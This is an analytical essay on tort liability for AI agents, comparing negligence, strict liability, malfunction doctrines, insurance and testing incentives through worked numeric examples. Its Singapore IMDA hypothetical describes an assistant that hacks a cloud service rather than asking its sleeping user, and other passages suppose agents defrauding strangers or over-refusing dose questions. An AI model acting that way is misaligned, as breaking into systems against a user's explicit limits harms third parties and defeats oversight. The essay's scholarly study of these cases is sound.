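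Abbott wants to get safer machines into use sooner. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer driver one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second computer of the original kind reduces it to 20. So once machines are much safer than people, weakening manufacturers' incentive to perfect them can be worth it if that speeds up adoption.

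The change would probably help manufacturers less than Abbott expects, because the risk-utility test already resembles negligence. His test could even be harsher on them. Suppose an agent checks for connected services before 999 deletions in 1,000, and no affordable change would make it more reliable. Under the risk-utility test, a jury might well find the design reasonable. Abbott's test would instead compare the one unchecked deletion with what a reasonable person would do, and a human engineer who skips an obvious check is careless on that occasion, however reliable they usually are. Abbott accepts this consequence, since he thinks accident victims may demand careful conduct no matter how well the manufacturer designed the computer.

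Abbott would eventually judge people against computers too. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man whose haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages argued that he had done his best with limited intelligence, but the court still held him to the standard of ordinary prudence. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later wrote that the slips of a man born "hasty and awkward" trouble his neighbours as much as guilty neglect would. Abbott thinks that all human drivers will be hasty and awkward compared with computers.

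In his example, a driver travelling at 40 mph hits a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead. If the same model of car under automated control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. This standard would apply only where using a computer was practical, so nobody would have to buy a perfectly safe car for $1 million. Computers would in time face the same standard, and a court could judge a self-driving Audi by how quickly a self-driving Volvo stops.

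### Diamantis's combined injury rate

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes a simpler test: an AI system is negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for people and AI systems engaged in the same type of conduct. Diamantis thinks comparing AI only with people would set too low a bar, because AI should outperform them at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible because there are too few similar systems. A combined rate is available from the start and becomes more demanding as AI improves and spreads.

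Suppose humans drive 90 million miles with 4 crashes per million, and AI systems drive 10 million miles with 2 per million. The combined rate is

(90 × 4 + 10 × 2) ÷ 100 = 3.8 crashes per million miles.

A new system with 3.9 crashes per million miles fails the standard, although it crashes less often than human drivers. If humans and AI systems each drove 50 million miles at the same crash rates as before, the standard would fall to 3.0. If AI systems did all the driving, it would fall to 2.0, and any system with a higher crash rate than the AI average would be negligent.

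Diamantis says this gives companies a reason to release every system that makes us safer overall and no others. That is true only if each new system replaces a typical mix of existing drivers. A system with a rate of 3.9 that replaced only humans would fail, even though it would prevent one crash per 10 million miles. One with a rate of 3.7 that took passengers only from AI taxis would pass, despite adding 17 crashes over the same distance.

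It would also be hard to tell whether a system was above or below the line. Crashes depend partly on chance, so distinguishing a rate of 3.9 from one of 3.8 with reasonable confidence would take about 1.5 billion miles, more than five times the driverless mileage behind Waymo's published safety record. Yet over 10 million miles, a company with a rate of 3.9 would pay for all 39 of its crashes, while one with a rate of 3.7 would pay for none of its 37.

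More basically, a rate doesn't show what anyone could have known in a particular case. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that a company whose self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone would not be liable if its system caused fewer accidents than the baseline. By that standard, if the salon agent deleted live volumes half as often as human engineers, its developer would owe nothing, even though one command would have shown that the volume was live. Conversely, a developer whose agent had a poor overall rate could be liable even for a loss that no check would have prevented.

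Judging agents by their accident rates gives developers some incentive to make them check, because an agent that looks before deleting will have fewer accidents. But a developer whose accident rate is already well below the allowed maximum would avoid no further liability by adding a $1 lookup, even if the Hand formula required one, at least until its competitors brought that maximum down.

Abbott relies less on averages. He uses them to decide whether the negligence standard applies, and the court then judges the particular act. Suppose diagnostic software generally outperforms doctors but is worse at spotting lung cancer. If it missed a lung cancer that a doctor should have found, Abbott would expect its supplier to be liable. Diamantis's answer could depend on whether the court counted errors in all diagnoses or only in those involving lung cancer.

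### Holding people to the standard

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) focuses on people. Many legal rules depend on intent, and today's AI does not have intentions in the way humans do, so companies might escape liability by using it. Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would also hold the people who design and use the programs to objective standards, usually reasonable care. A company that used AI in a fiduciary role, such as a trustee's, where the client's interests must come first, would owe the highest care.

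They argue that the law considers a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect liberty. For example, American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. This reason for leniency does not apply to software, which has no such fear.

Ayres and Balkin also say that people should not generally get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. This could help the salons. If the booking firm's own engineer would have been careless to delete the volume without looking, the firm should not be better off for having given the job to software, and the court would not have to decide whether software can be careless.

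However, they reject the comparison between a language model and a careless journalist. Under the law, a journalist should research a topic and investigate sources before publishing, but a language model is a prediction system that generates text on request. They would therefore treat a model that generates false accusations of crimes as a badly designed product. Their description of a language model was reasonable for most chatbots in 2024, but it fits a coding agent poorly. The salon agent could open files and run commands, and customers buy such agents partly to investigate problems. It seems fair to compare the agent with a person who failed to check, if only as evidence of what the developer should have built.

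Yao uses the comparison in roughly this way. Despite its name, his "Reasonable Agent" standard is a duty of care for developers. They would have to build agents that verify the limits on a task, show how reliable their information is, check with the user while they work and keep a log. An agent's failure to do one of these things would be evidence against its developer.

### The careful model and the bad database

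The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks courts should mainly judge the developer's own care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he objects to holding developers vicariously liable for the "negligence" of their models. In his main example, a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible. The model says yes, but the mushroom is poisonous, and the user eats it and becomes badly ill.

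If the model made the answer up, one could compare it to a professional who invents advice for a client. But suppose it took the answer from a reference database that its developer had connected to it. The court would then have to decide whether the model should have known that the database was unreliable, and even whether it should have trusted its own developer. Trusting the database may have been perfectly reasonable, in which case the model was careful. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that this should excuse a developer who was careless in supplying the database. (He leaves open whether American free-speech law would protect the developer.)

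The salon case has the same structure, since the firm's misleading conventions are a good excuse for the agent but a reason to blame the firm.

Information can also be split between models. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who shows signs of being suicidal in a conversation with one chatbot, which keeps a record. A week later, the user asks another model from the same developer about the heights of nearby buildings. The second model answers because it has no record of the earlier conversation. Judged separately, neither model may have been careless, so the developer would face less liability than if the user had returned to the first model. But the developer had the warning either way, and should be judged on whether it ought to have acted on it.

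He also worries that holding developers liable for a model's careless conduct could distort their choice of safeguards. To stop criminals from using a model's hacking abilities, a developer could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could verify users' identities before giving them access. Such liability gives the developer some reason to prefer the training, even when identity checks would work as well or better.

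The best reply is that courts can apply both tests. When an employer gives a careful employee false information, a court can find that the employee did nothing wrong and still hold the employer liable for its own carelessness. Ramakrishnan accepts that his examples of careful models do not rule out combining the two kinds of liability, but he thinks combining them would still distort the choice between training and identity checks. The distortion would be smaller if courts reliably penalised developers for not verifying users.

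Abbott could reply that the database is not part of the computer whose act the court is judging. He applies negligence only to the part of a machine that does a person's job, so a driverless taxi's engine remains an ordinary product. The database might also be an ordinary product, but the court in *Winter* refused to treat a mushroom encyclopaedia as one, so the user would probably have to show that the developer chose or maintained the database carelessly, as Ramakrishnan recommends.

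Ramakrishnan concedes that judging the model's conduct has one advantage, because it could cover financial losses for which the developer would not otherwise be liable. If an agent defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable, a human who did the same would be liable. But the developer usually has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, however carelessly it tested the agent. He compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot seems to give share tips. The trader owes nothing to people who follow the tips, and existing negligence law treats the developer the same way.

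He proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. *Law-Following AI* (2025), which he wrote with three colleagues, notes that modern law always addresses its commands to human beings, and it argues for designing agents to obey the law.

The new duty would not help the salons, because their volume was deleted by mistake. They might do better with his proposed malfunction doctrine for negligence. It would let a claim go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. The salons would still face an obstacle because their losses were purely financial.

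The comparison with people may be easier for intentional wrongs. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the legally relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. Negligence is harder because a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could examine for carelessness.

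### Choosing a comparison group

Statistical baselines like Diamantis's avoid that difficulty, since a court can count errors without knowing how the model reached its answers. Ramakrishnan replies that the comparison becomes circular once everyone uses the same model. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 5% of cases and a new model misses it in 3%. Nearly every doctor adopts the model, so the professional error rate falls to 3%. If a bad update later raises the model's error rate to 8%, the professional rate rises with it, and the model still looks no worse than average. A patient harmed by the update would be left with a claim against a doctor who did what almost every other doctor does.

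Courts could keep using the 5% rate from before the model arrived, which would at least catch the bad update. But that figure would become too lenient as medicine improved. Abbott suggests courts might instead compare a system with the safest technology available, which would work as long as a rival system existed. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, matching the rest of a profession should not by itself decide whether conduct was reasonable anyway.

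General-purpose agents raise a different difficulty, because there is no natural group of people to compare them with. Ramakrishnan imagines a household assistant that malfunctions and burns down a smart home, and a coding agent that is asked to replace a banned video site and fills the new one with illicit pornography it has fabricated. It is also unclear whether to compare such agents with others that have the same architecture, computing power or kind of task. If another company built the software around the model, the court would also have to decide whether to compare models or whole systems.

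One could compare individual actions instead. Nobody does everything a household assistant does, but people do turn on stoves, and engineers delete storage volumes. The result can still depend on how narrowly one defines the action. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 1 volume in 2,000 and human engineers wrongly delete 1 in 1,000. Among volumes with "test" in their names, which make up 1% of deletions, the agent is wrong in 1 case in 50 and the engineers in 1 in 200. The agent meets the engineers' standard for deletions in general but falls far short of it for the kind that harmed the salons. The narrower comparison is more relevant to the salons' claim, but it uses far fewer cases.

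An expert could replay the task with and without an extra check instead of looking for a comparison group. But the court would then be deciding whether the developer should have added that check, which is the ordinary question in a design defect case.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) objects more broadly to treating AI as either a person or a product. He argues that both approaches examine the system as a self-contained object and play down the human work behind it, such as testing and choosing training data.

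### What counts as "the same circumstances"

Any comparison with a reasonable person also has to specify what that person knows and can do. For automated driving, Choi cites the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who expects product claims to depend on whether a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better "under the same circumstances". The comparison is fairly clear for a car approaching a child on a dry road. It is much less clear for a coding agent, which reads far faster than any engineer but may lack context an engineer would have picked up at work.

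An agent's speed should raise the standard it is held to. American negligence law already expects people with unusual skill or knowledge to use it. If the only record of the rerouted booking service was on page 300 of an incident archive, a court might excuse an engineer who had only ten minutes to search and missed it, but an agent that could read the whole archive in a minute would not have that excuse.

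Missing context is more difficult. An engineer who had worked through the outage might remember what happened to the volume. A court could compare the agent with that engineer, or with someone who had only the agent's files and tools. The second comparison seems fairer if the aim is to judge the agent's choice. But it would make an agent look more reasonable the less its company told it, which is the database problem again. A court that used it would therefore also have to examine why the agent had so little information.

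Even the second comparison does not excuse every uninformed choice, because people can know that they lack context. A sensible contractor on the first day of a job may not know about the outage, but would realise that a volume's name might be out of date and ask before deleting the volume. The blind claimants in Philadelphia were likewise expected to make up for what they could not see. Under *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the law makes no such allowance for poor judgment, so a developer could not defend the agent by saying that it was bad at recognising what it did not know.

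The same standard can therefore require more checking from an agent than from an experienced employee. Suppose again that a wrong deletion costs $20,000 and that a $25 question to a colleague catches 95% of mistakes. For an experienced engineer who is wrong once in 2,000 deletions, asking would save only $9.50 on average, less than the question costs, so the engineer can reasonably go ahead without asking. An agent without the engineer's background knowledge might be wrong once in 200 deletions. Asking would then save $95 on average, so the agent should ask.

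## Who should pay when nobody was careless?

An agent can also do everything a careful engineer would do and still cause a loss. Suppose the booking firm's agent finds no services connected to a volume, confirms this with a colleague who knows the system, and deletes the volume. The deletion triggers an undiscovered fault in the data centre's software that no reasonable check would have revealed. The fault wipes a neighbouring volume, and a firm of architects loses six weeks of drawings.

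Under negligence law, the architects bear the loss. Herbosch points out that leaving losses where they fall is a deliberate policy choice, even though it seems passive. In a few situations, the law already makes someone else pay, even if they were careful.

### Mistakes about other people's property

In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), men hunting wolves in Illinois shot a dog that looked very much like one. They had acted in good faith, but the appeals court still made them pay the dog's owner $50. They had meant to shoot the animal, so mistaking it for a wolf was no defence, and the court did not have to decide whether they should have looked more closely.

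The same rule applies to someone who walks onto a neighbour's land thinking it is their own, or throws out another person's furniture by mistake. An agent deleting the wrong volume seems similar, but the rule requires a person who meant to do the act. If the engineer had told the agent to delete that volume, the engineer would be like the hunters. But an engineer who only asks for more free space has not chosen a volume, and the agent that chose it is not a person. A court could attribute the agent's choice to the booking firm, but that would be a big step.

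Courts also disagree about whether data can be the subject of such a claim. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that electronic records can, while English courts have largely confined the claim to physical things. It is even harder to sue over an intrusion that doesn't damage the system. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and forces the company to spend heavily investigating the threat. He thinks tort law currently gives the company no remedy, citing *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which California's Supreme Court rejected a claim over unwanted emails that had not harmed Intel's computers.

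The rule does not help owners who caused the mistake themselves. The booking firm left a test name on a live volume, so it would have little basis for complaining that someone believed the name. The salons did not choose the name, so their claim would be stronger. The architects' claim would be weaker, because the agent never meant to touch their volume. Similarly, if the hunters had shot a real wolf and the bullet had then hit a dog nobody could have seen, the dog's owner would have had to prove negligence.

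### Damage done to avoid a greater loss

In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they broke, while the waves threw it against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's Supreme Court accepted that staying had been prudent. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately keeping it where it damaged the dock. If the storm had disabled the ship and driven it into the dock, the owner would have owed nothing.

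This principle would suit an agent that knowingly sacrifices someone else's property. Suppose the booking service's disk is almost full, and the agent keeps the service running by erasing another company's files on a shared system. That might be the best choice available, but the booking firm should still pay for the files. It makes little difference that software made the choice, since the firm kept the benefit.

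But *Vincent* concerns a known trade-off. In the salon case, the agent thought it was deleting rubbish, so it did not knowingly sacrifice one thing to save another. The precedent therefore fits poorly with mistakes caused by missing information.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held the mill owner liable without proof that he had been careless. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting. The third Restatement of Torts limits the rule to activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

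A coding agent that tidies storage fails both conditions. Ramakrishnan expects the common-use condition to become a problem even for models with very dangerous abilities, as more companies learn to build them. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users.

Legislatures can ignore these limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model law that would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as when a model helps someone develop a bioweapon. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed a broader version in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due out in 2027. He would treat the development of some advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and would allow punitive damages when a modest harm shows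 that the developer ran a risk too large for anyone to insure. If an agent disrupted a hospital's appointments in a way that could easily have shut down its intensive care unit, the damages could reflect the risk of that shutdown.

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Suppose one model can attack a power grid by itself, a second can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third can find them only in simple code. They differ mainly in how much risk they create, which negligence law already takes into account. A law that applies only when harm exceeds a certain amount avoids some of this difficulty, but it would not help the salons or the architects.

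### A case where everyone took safeguards

Between March and May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 members of the country's legal community, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to discuss who should be responsible for what AI agents do. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical case they considered.

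Alice uses an agent as a personal assistant. She tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, and keeps her personal details in a cloud document that it can read. One night she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight, but the cloud service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the service to get the document. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the step as high-impact and would normally have asked, but Alice was asleep and the class might have filled up.

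The group considered what each party could have done. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and disclosed how often it failed to ask for confirmation. The company that built the assistant could have tested it for illegal shortcuts. Alice could have watched it constantly, but that would be a heavy burden for someone using an assistant. The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone took reasonable care.

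Members disagreed about whether strict liability was the answer. Supporters thought it would spare victims a costly argument over whether the training, the design or the instructions were to blame. One company could pay first and then recover shares from the others. Critics worried that unlimited liability would keep firms out of some markets, that users would become less careful, and that careful companies would be treated no better than careless ones. The last objection seems overstated, because a developer that tests well should have fewer accidents to pay for.

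The group also discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, to consumer cases, or to a maximum sum. Another possible limit was the number of steps between the agent and the victim. Under that limit, strict liability might cover the cloud provider but not the customers whose data leaked. IMDA makes no recommendation, and most of the group thought the existing common law could deal with many cases.

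Alice's agent had the information that mattered, because it knew she wanted to be asked. A place in a class could not justify breaking into a computer system, so the agent behaved badly even if every company had been careful. In the architects' case, nobody was careless and the agent also behaved sensibly. Several proposals that would compensate the cloud provider would give the architects nothing.

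### What the proposals do with a sensible mistake

One proposal, made by Anat Lior in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), is to treat AI agents like employees, whose employer is liable for their wrongs however carefully it chose and supervised them. Ramakrishnan describes such proposals as making developers and users pay when a system does something that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful if a person did it. The cloud provider would then have a claim, because a human assistant who hacked its servers would have committed a wrong. The architects would have no claim, because a human engineer would have done nothing wrong by deleting the first volume.

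*Ranson* complicates this in the salons' favour. A human employee who deliberately destroys someone else's property because of a mistake commits a wrong even if the mistake was reasonable, and the employer has to pay. If courts treated the agent as an employee and the salons' data as their property, the salons could win without showing that anyone should have checked.

Employers pay only for wrongs connected with the employee's work. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that, while buying party supplies, starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. The fraud would probably fall outside the agent's "employment". A model also does not act for its developer once someone has downloaded it and is running it independently. The stranger might therefore have no claim, even though testing could perhaps have shown the developer that its model tended to commit fraud.

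A 2025 Rhode Island bill linked to Weil's work, S 358, also compared agents with people. It would have made developers liable, however careful they had been, for certain injuries to people who were not using the system, if the system's conduct would have been negligent, an intentional tort or a crime in a human. The bill would generally not have made them liable for a system's sensible mistakes. The legislature did not pass it in the 2025 session.

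Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine stays within negligence law but would let victims of a clear malfunction go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. He suggests defining a malfunction as conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, as a breach of a clear safety expectation, or as either one. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction but would not have to. He also considers a stronger version in which the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken care.

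He has two main reasons. An obvious malfunction is strong evidence that the developer either missed a serious risk or knew about it and released the model anyway. Victims may also struggle to find an independent expert, because many people who understand these models used to work for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access. One objection is that requiring victims to prove carelessness uncovers useful information about how companies behave. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

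The doctrine would do little for people harmed by a sensible mistake. Ramakrishnan contrasts a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information with one that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. He would make damages easier to recover only in the first case. The architects' case resembles the second. The salons' case falls between them, because people may expect a tool that frees up space not to erase a live service.

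Herbosch starts from the victim's position instead. A client who switches from a lawyer to an AI tool has chosen to rely on it and can decide how far to trust it. A cyclist hit by a partly automated car has made no such choice and may not know that AI was involved. Making the cyclist bear the loss cannot encourage better decisions about AI, so Herbosch thinks outsiders like the cyclist should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer.

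He would generally make the developer strictly liable to outsiders but finds that rule too rigid for deployers. A deployer's duty of care would instead grow with how much the developer had told it. Even customers who chose to rely on a complex agent could claim from the developer, because they can't fully understand the agent's risks. They would recover less if they had been careless.

The salons and the architects are outsiders, so both could receive compensation under this approach. But the developer might then pay for a problem it could not have discovered. In the salon case, the booking firm knew the volume was live, and in the architects' case, the fault was in the data centre's software. Strict liability would be easier to defend if the developer could recover some or all of the money from a party that caused the problem or could have found it.

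| Rule | Alice's agent hacks the cloud provider | A careful deletion wipes the architects' files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The cloud provider bears the loss if everyone took care | The architects bear the loss |
| Liability for the agent as if it were an employee | The company or person responsible for the agent pays | The architects bear the loss |
| Malfunction doctrine | A jury may infer that the developer was careless | The architects probably bear the loss |
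| Strict liability to outsiders | The developer pays | The developer pays |

### Whether those who profit should pay

The fairness argument for strict liability is much older than AI. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine on an English road set fire to a farmer's hay. The owner of the engine had to pay even though nobody had been careless. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, the court reasoned that the owner of a profitable machine could pay for the damage it did, and that the public was better off without an unprofitable one.

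The argument fits the architects well. They gained nothing from the booking firm's agent, had no say in how the firm used it and could not have protected themselves by learning more about it. The firm saved an engineer's time by using the agent and could decide how much work to hand over to it. It seems unfair that the architects should pay for the accident.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that useful activities often benefit people who do not pay for them. Suppose a chatbot's developer earns $1 from each answer about safe doses of a medicine. Each answer is worth another $5 to users and their families, and causes an average of $3 of harm through misuse and errors. Society is $3 better off per answer, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $2 per answer and train the chatbot to refuse. The developer would let the chatbot keep answering if it were liable only for unjustified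 answers.

He also thinks strict liability for misuse would cover far too much. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to rob cryptocurrency wallets, the developer would have to compensate the owners. If a university carelessly adapted a model to diagnose rare diseases, the original developer could be liable for the resulting errors.

Weil answers that governments should support useful AI through grants, tax credits or prizes, so that developers can pay for the harm they cause without losing the reward for the good they do. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not change whether any one answer is worth giving. Even a heavily subsidised developer would lose $2 each time its chatbot discussed a dose, unless the government paid specifically for that kind of answer. He also points out that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, despite their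 enormous benefits to the public.

This objection is strong for medical advice but weaker for a coding agent, because most of the benefit goes to the customer who pays for it. Suppose again that one deletion in 2,000 is wrong, that each mistake costs $20,000, and that a $1 lookup catches 95% of mistakes. After the lookup, the average remaining loss is

0.05 × $20,000 ÷ 2,000 = $0.50 per deletion.

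A strictly liable developer would still add the lookup and leave out the $25 human approval, because approval would cost more than the harm it prevented. Both liability rules lead to the same precautions in this example, but they differ in who bears the remaining 50 cents. If the developer added it to the price, customers would give up only deletions that were barely worth doing.

### Insurance and compensation funds

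Strict liability helps victims only if the company can pay. A developer worth $2 billion has no more than that to lose, even if its model could cause $50 billion of harm. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing ruin after one disaster might take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Compulsory insurance could guarantee victims some money, and careful developers might pay lower premiums. But Ramakrishnan thinks the risks of general-purpose models are hard to insure because people can use them in so many ways. Many accidents may also happen at once. Insurers can usually predict how many car crashes they will pay for because most crashes are separate events, whereas one bad update could make the same agent delete files at thousands of companies.

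A compensation fund could pay victims without proof of fault. The US programme for vaccine injuries works roughly this way, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. New Zealand's much broader scheme replaced most lawsuits over personal injuries in 1974. Neither would cover the architects' drawings, so a fund for agents would need different rules about which losses counted. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

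Herbosch would combine strict liability with insurance or public subsidies, so that society bears part of the cost of accidents in return for the benefits it gets from AI. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government scheme, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but doubts that victims should have to win a lawsuit before claiming from it. He also questions why it should be limited to injuries caused by AI. Someone hit by a careful human driver may need the money just as much.

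### Where American legislation stands

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, were defending existing law, which mostly requires carelessness, a defect or intent, even though Bessent's wording sounds like strict liability. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to cause conflicts over who pays.

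Members of Congress have proposed several changes, which would treat a careful developer very differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc says the developer's liability depends on whether it failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities. If so, a developer that had set such limits might owe nothing for the break-in by Alice's agent.

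Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and reasonable care would not be a defence, according to Stanciuc. Of these proposals, it looks the most promising for outsiders such as the architects, if it covers their kind of loss.

The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, would make AI systems products under federal law and let people sue in federal court. A summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, lists defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about the product and strict liability as grounds for suing a developer. A design claim would require a feasible alternative design, but circumstantial evidence could help show that the product was defective. The National Law Review's summary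 (2025) adds that deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. The Act would settle the American dispute over whether software is a product, but an agent that made a sensible mistake might still not be defective.

The Act had not become law by August 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law that month, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

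## Do liability rules encourage companies to find out more or to stay ignorant?

Months before any accident, a developer decides how thoroughly to investigate its agent's behavior on a particular kind of task. If it doesn't investigate, the information the agent lacks may not exist anywhere by the time the agent acts. Liability rules influence that decision because they determine what the company pays in either case.

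### What a test is worth to a company

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered a company that does not yet know whether its activity is dangerous. He found that strict liability leads the company to acquire the right amount of information. Negligence does so only if courts ask what the company should have learned, and not just whether its precautions suited what it knew.

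Suppose a developer wants its agent to clean up storage on a new hosting platform. There is a 10% chance that deleting a volume there also destroys the backups. If it does, the expected harm is $200,000 unless the developer adds a $30,000 safeguard. A $5,000 test would show whether the platform has this problem.

A developer that has not run the test should leave out the safeguard, because $30,000 is more than 10% of $200,000. Its ignorance then costs society an expected $20,000. A developer that runs the test has only a 10% chance of needing the safeguard, so the expected cost is

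$5,000 + 0.1 × $30,000 = $8,000.

The developer's own costs depend on the rule:

| Rule | Developer's cost if it stays ignorant | Developer's cost if it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Negligence, judged on what it knew | $0 | $8,000 |
| Negligence, judged on what it should have known | $20,000 | $8,000 |

Shavell (2002) explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that under strict liability, injurers pay for all the harm they cause, so their total costs equal society's. This gives an AI developer a reason to test its agent.

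A court that looked only at what the developer knew would excuse it, since the safeguard was not worth buying on a 10% chance of danger. The developer would therefore refuse even a free test, because taking it would create a 10% chance of having to buy the safeguard. A court that asked what the developer should have known would hold it liable for skipping such a cheap and useful test, so the developer would test.

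The lenient rule encourages ignorance when dangers are rare. If the chance of danger were 20%, the expected harm would be $40,000, and even an ignorant developer would need the safeguard to count as careful. It would then be willing to pay for a test that might let it leave the safeguard out. In this example, an ignorant developer can omit the safeguard without being liable only when the chance of danger is below 15%. The chance of a wrong deletion or similar accident is probably well below that for most tasks.

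Negligence law mostly uses the stricter version, through constructive knowledge, which treats a company as knowing what it should have found out. But a court then has to work out how much a test that nobody ran would have cost and what it would have revealed, and the developer knows far more about both than the court or the victim. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to work this out.

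### When companies learn too much

A negligence rule can also make companies spend too much on finding out. In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) found that companies' demand for accurate advice about their liability before they act is right under strict liability but excessive under negligence. This is because a company that meets the standard of care under negligence pays nothing for the harm that still occurs.

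To see this, suppose the safeguard only reduces the harm on a dangerous platform from $200,000 to $80,000, and the test costs $12,000. Testing now costs society

$12,000 + 0.1 × ($30,000 + $80,000) = $23,000,

which is more than the $20,000 cost of ignorance. But once the developer has tested and added any safeguard it needs, the victims bear the remaining $8,000 of expected harm. The developer pays only $15,000. If the court would otherwise hold it liable for every accident on a dangerous platform, it runs a test that is not worth its price.

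A strictly liable developer would skip this test, as would one that expected the court to recognise that it was too expensive. The duty to inquire should therefore cover only worthwhile inquiries, just as it does for a single check before a deletion. For AI agents, I think too little testing is a greater worry than too much, since the unnecessary test here wastes only $3,000 and its results might be useful later.

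Kaplow and Shavell also found that, under both rules, companies seek too much advice about the mistakes courts are likely to make. A developer that pays consultants to predict how much hindsight will influence a jury may save money, but the advice does not help it build a safer agent.

### Companies that are insured or cannot pay

The calculations so far assume that the developer cares only about its average costs. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) considers companies that dislike uncertainty and can buy liability insurance. Getting information exposes such a company to "classification risk", the risk of discovering that its activity is one of the dangerous ones.

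Suppose the safeguard costs $150,000 and again removes all the harm, while the test costs $3,000. Under strict liability, an insured developer that stays ignorant pays a fair premium of $20,000. If it tests, it pays $3,000 on a safe platform and $153,000 on a dangerous one. That averages $18,000, but a small company might prefer the certain $20,000 and so have no use for the test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle count the company's exposure to risk as a cost to society, so in their model its decision to stay ignorant may even be the right one. This argument is much weaker for large developers, whose shareholders can spread their risks across many companies.

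An insurer can solve the problem by charging every customer $15,000 and paying for the safeguard whenever a test shows that it is necessary. A developer that tests would then pay $18,000 whatever it discovers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe such a policy, with a rebate for customers who learn that their activity is dangerous and take the proper care.

Insurance weakens a company's incentive to test when the insurer cannot see how carefully the company tests, because the company pays for the test while the insurer keeps most of the savings. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research showing that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside directors of companies had to pay personally in only 13 cases in 25 years. Insurers can still raise the premiums of customers with bad records, so some incentive remains.

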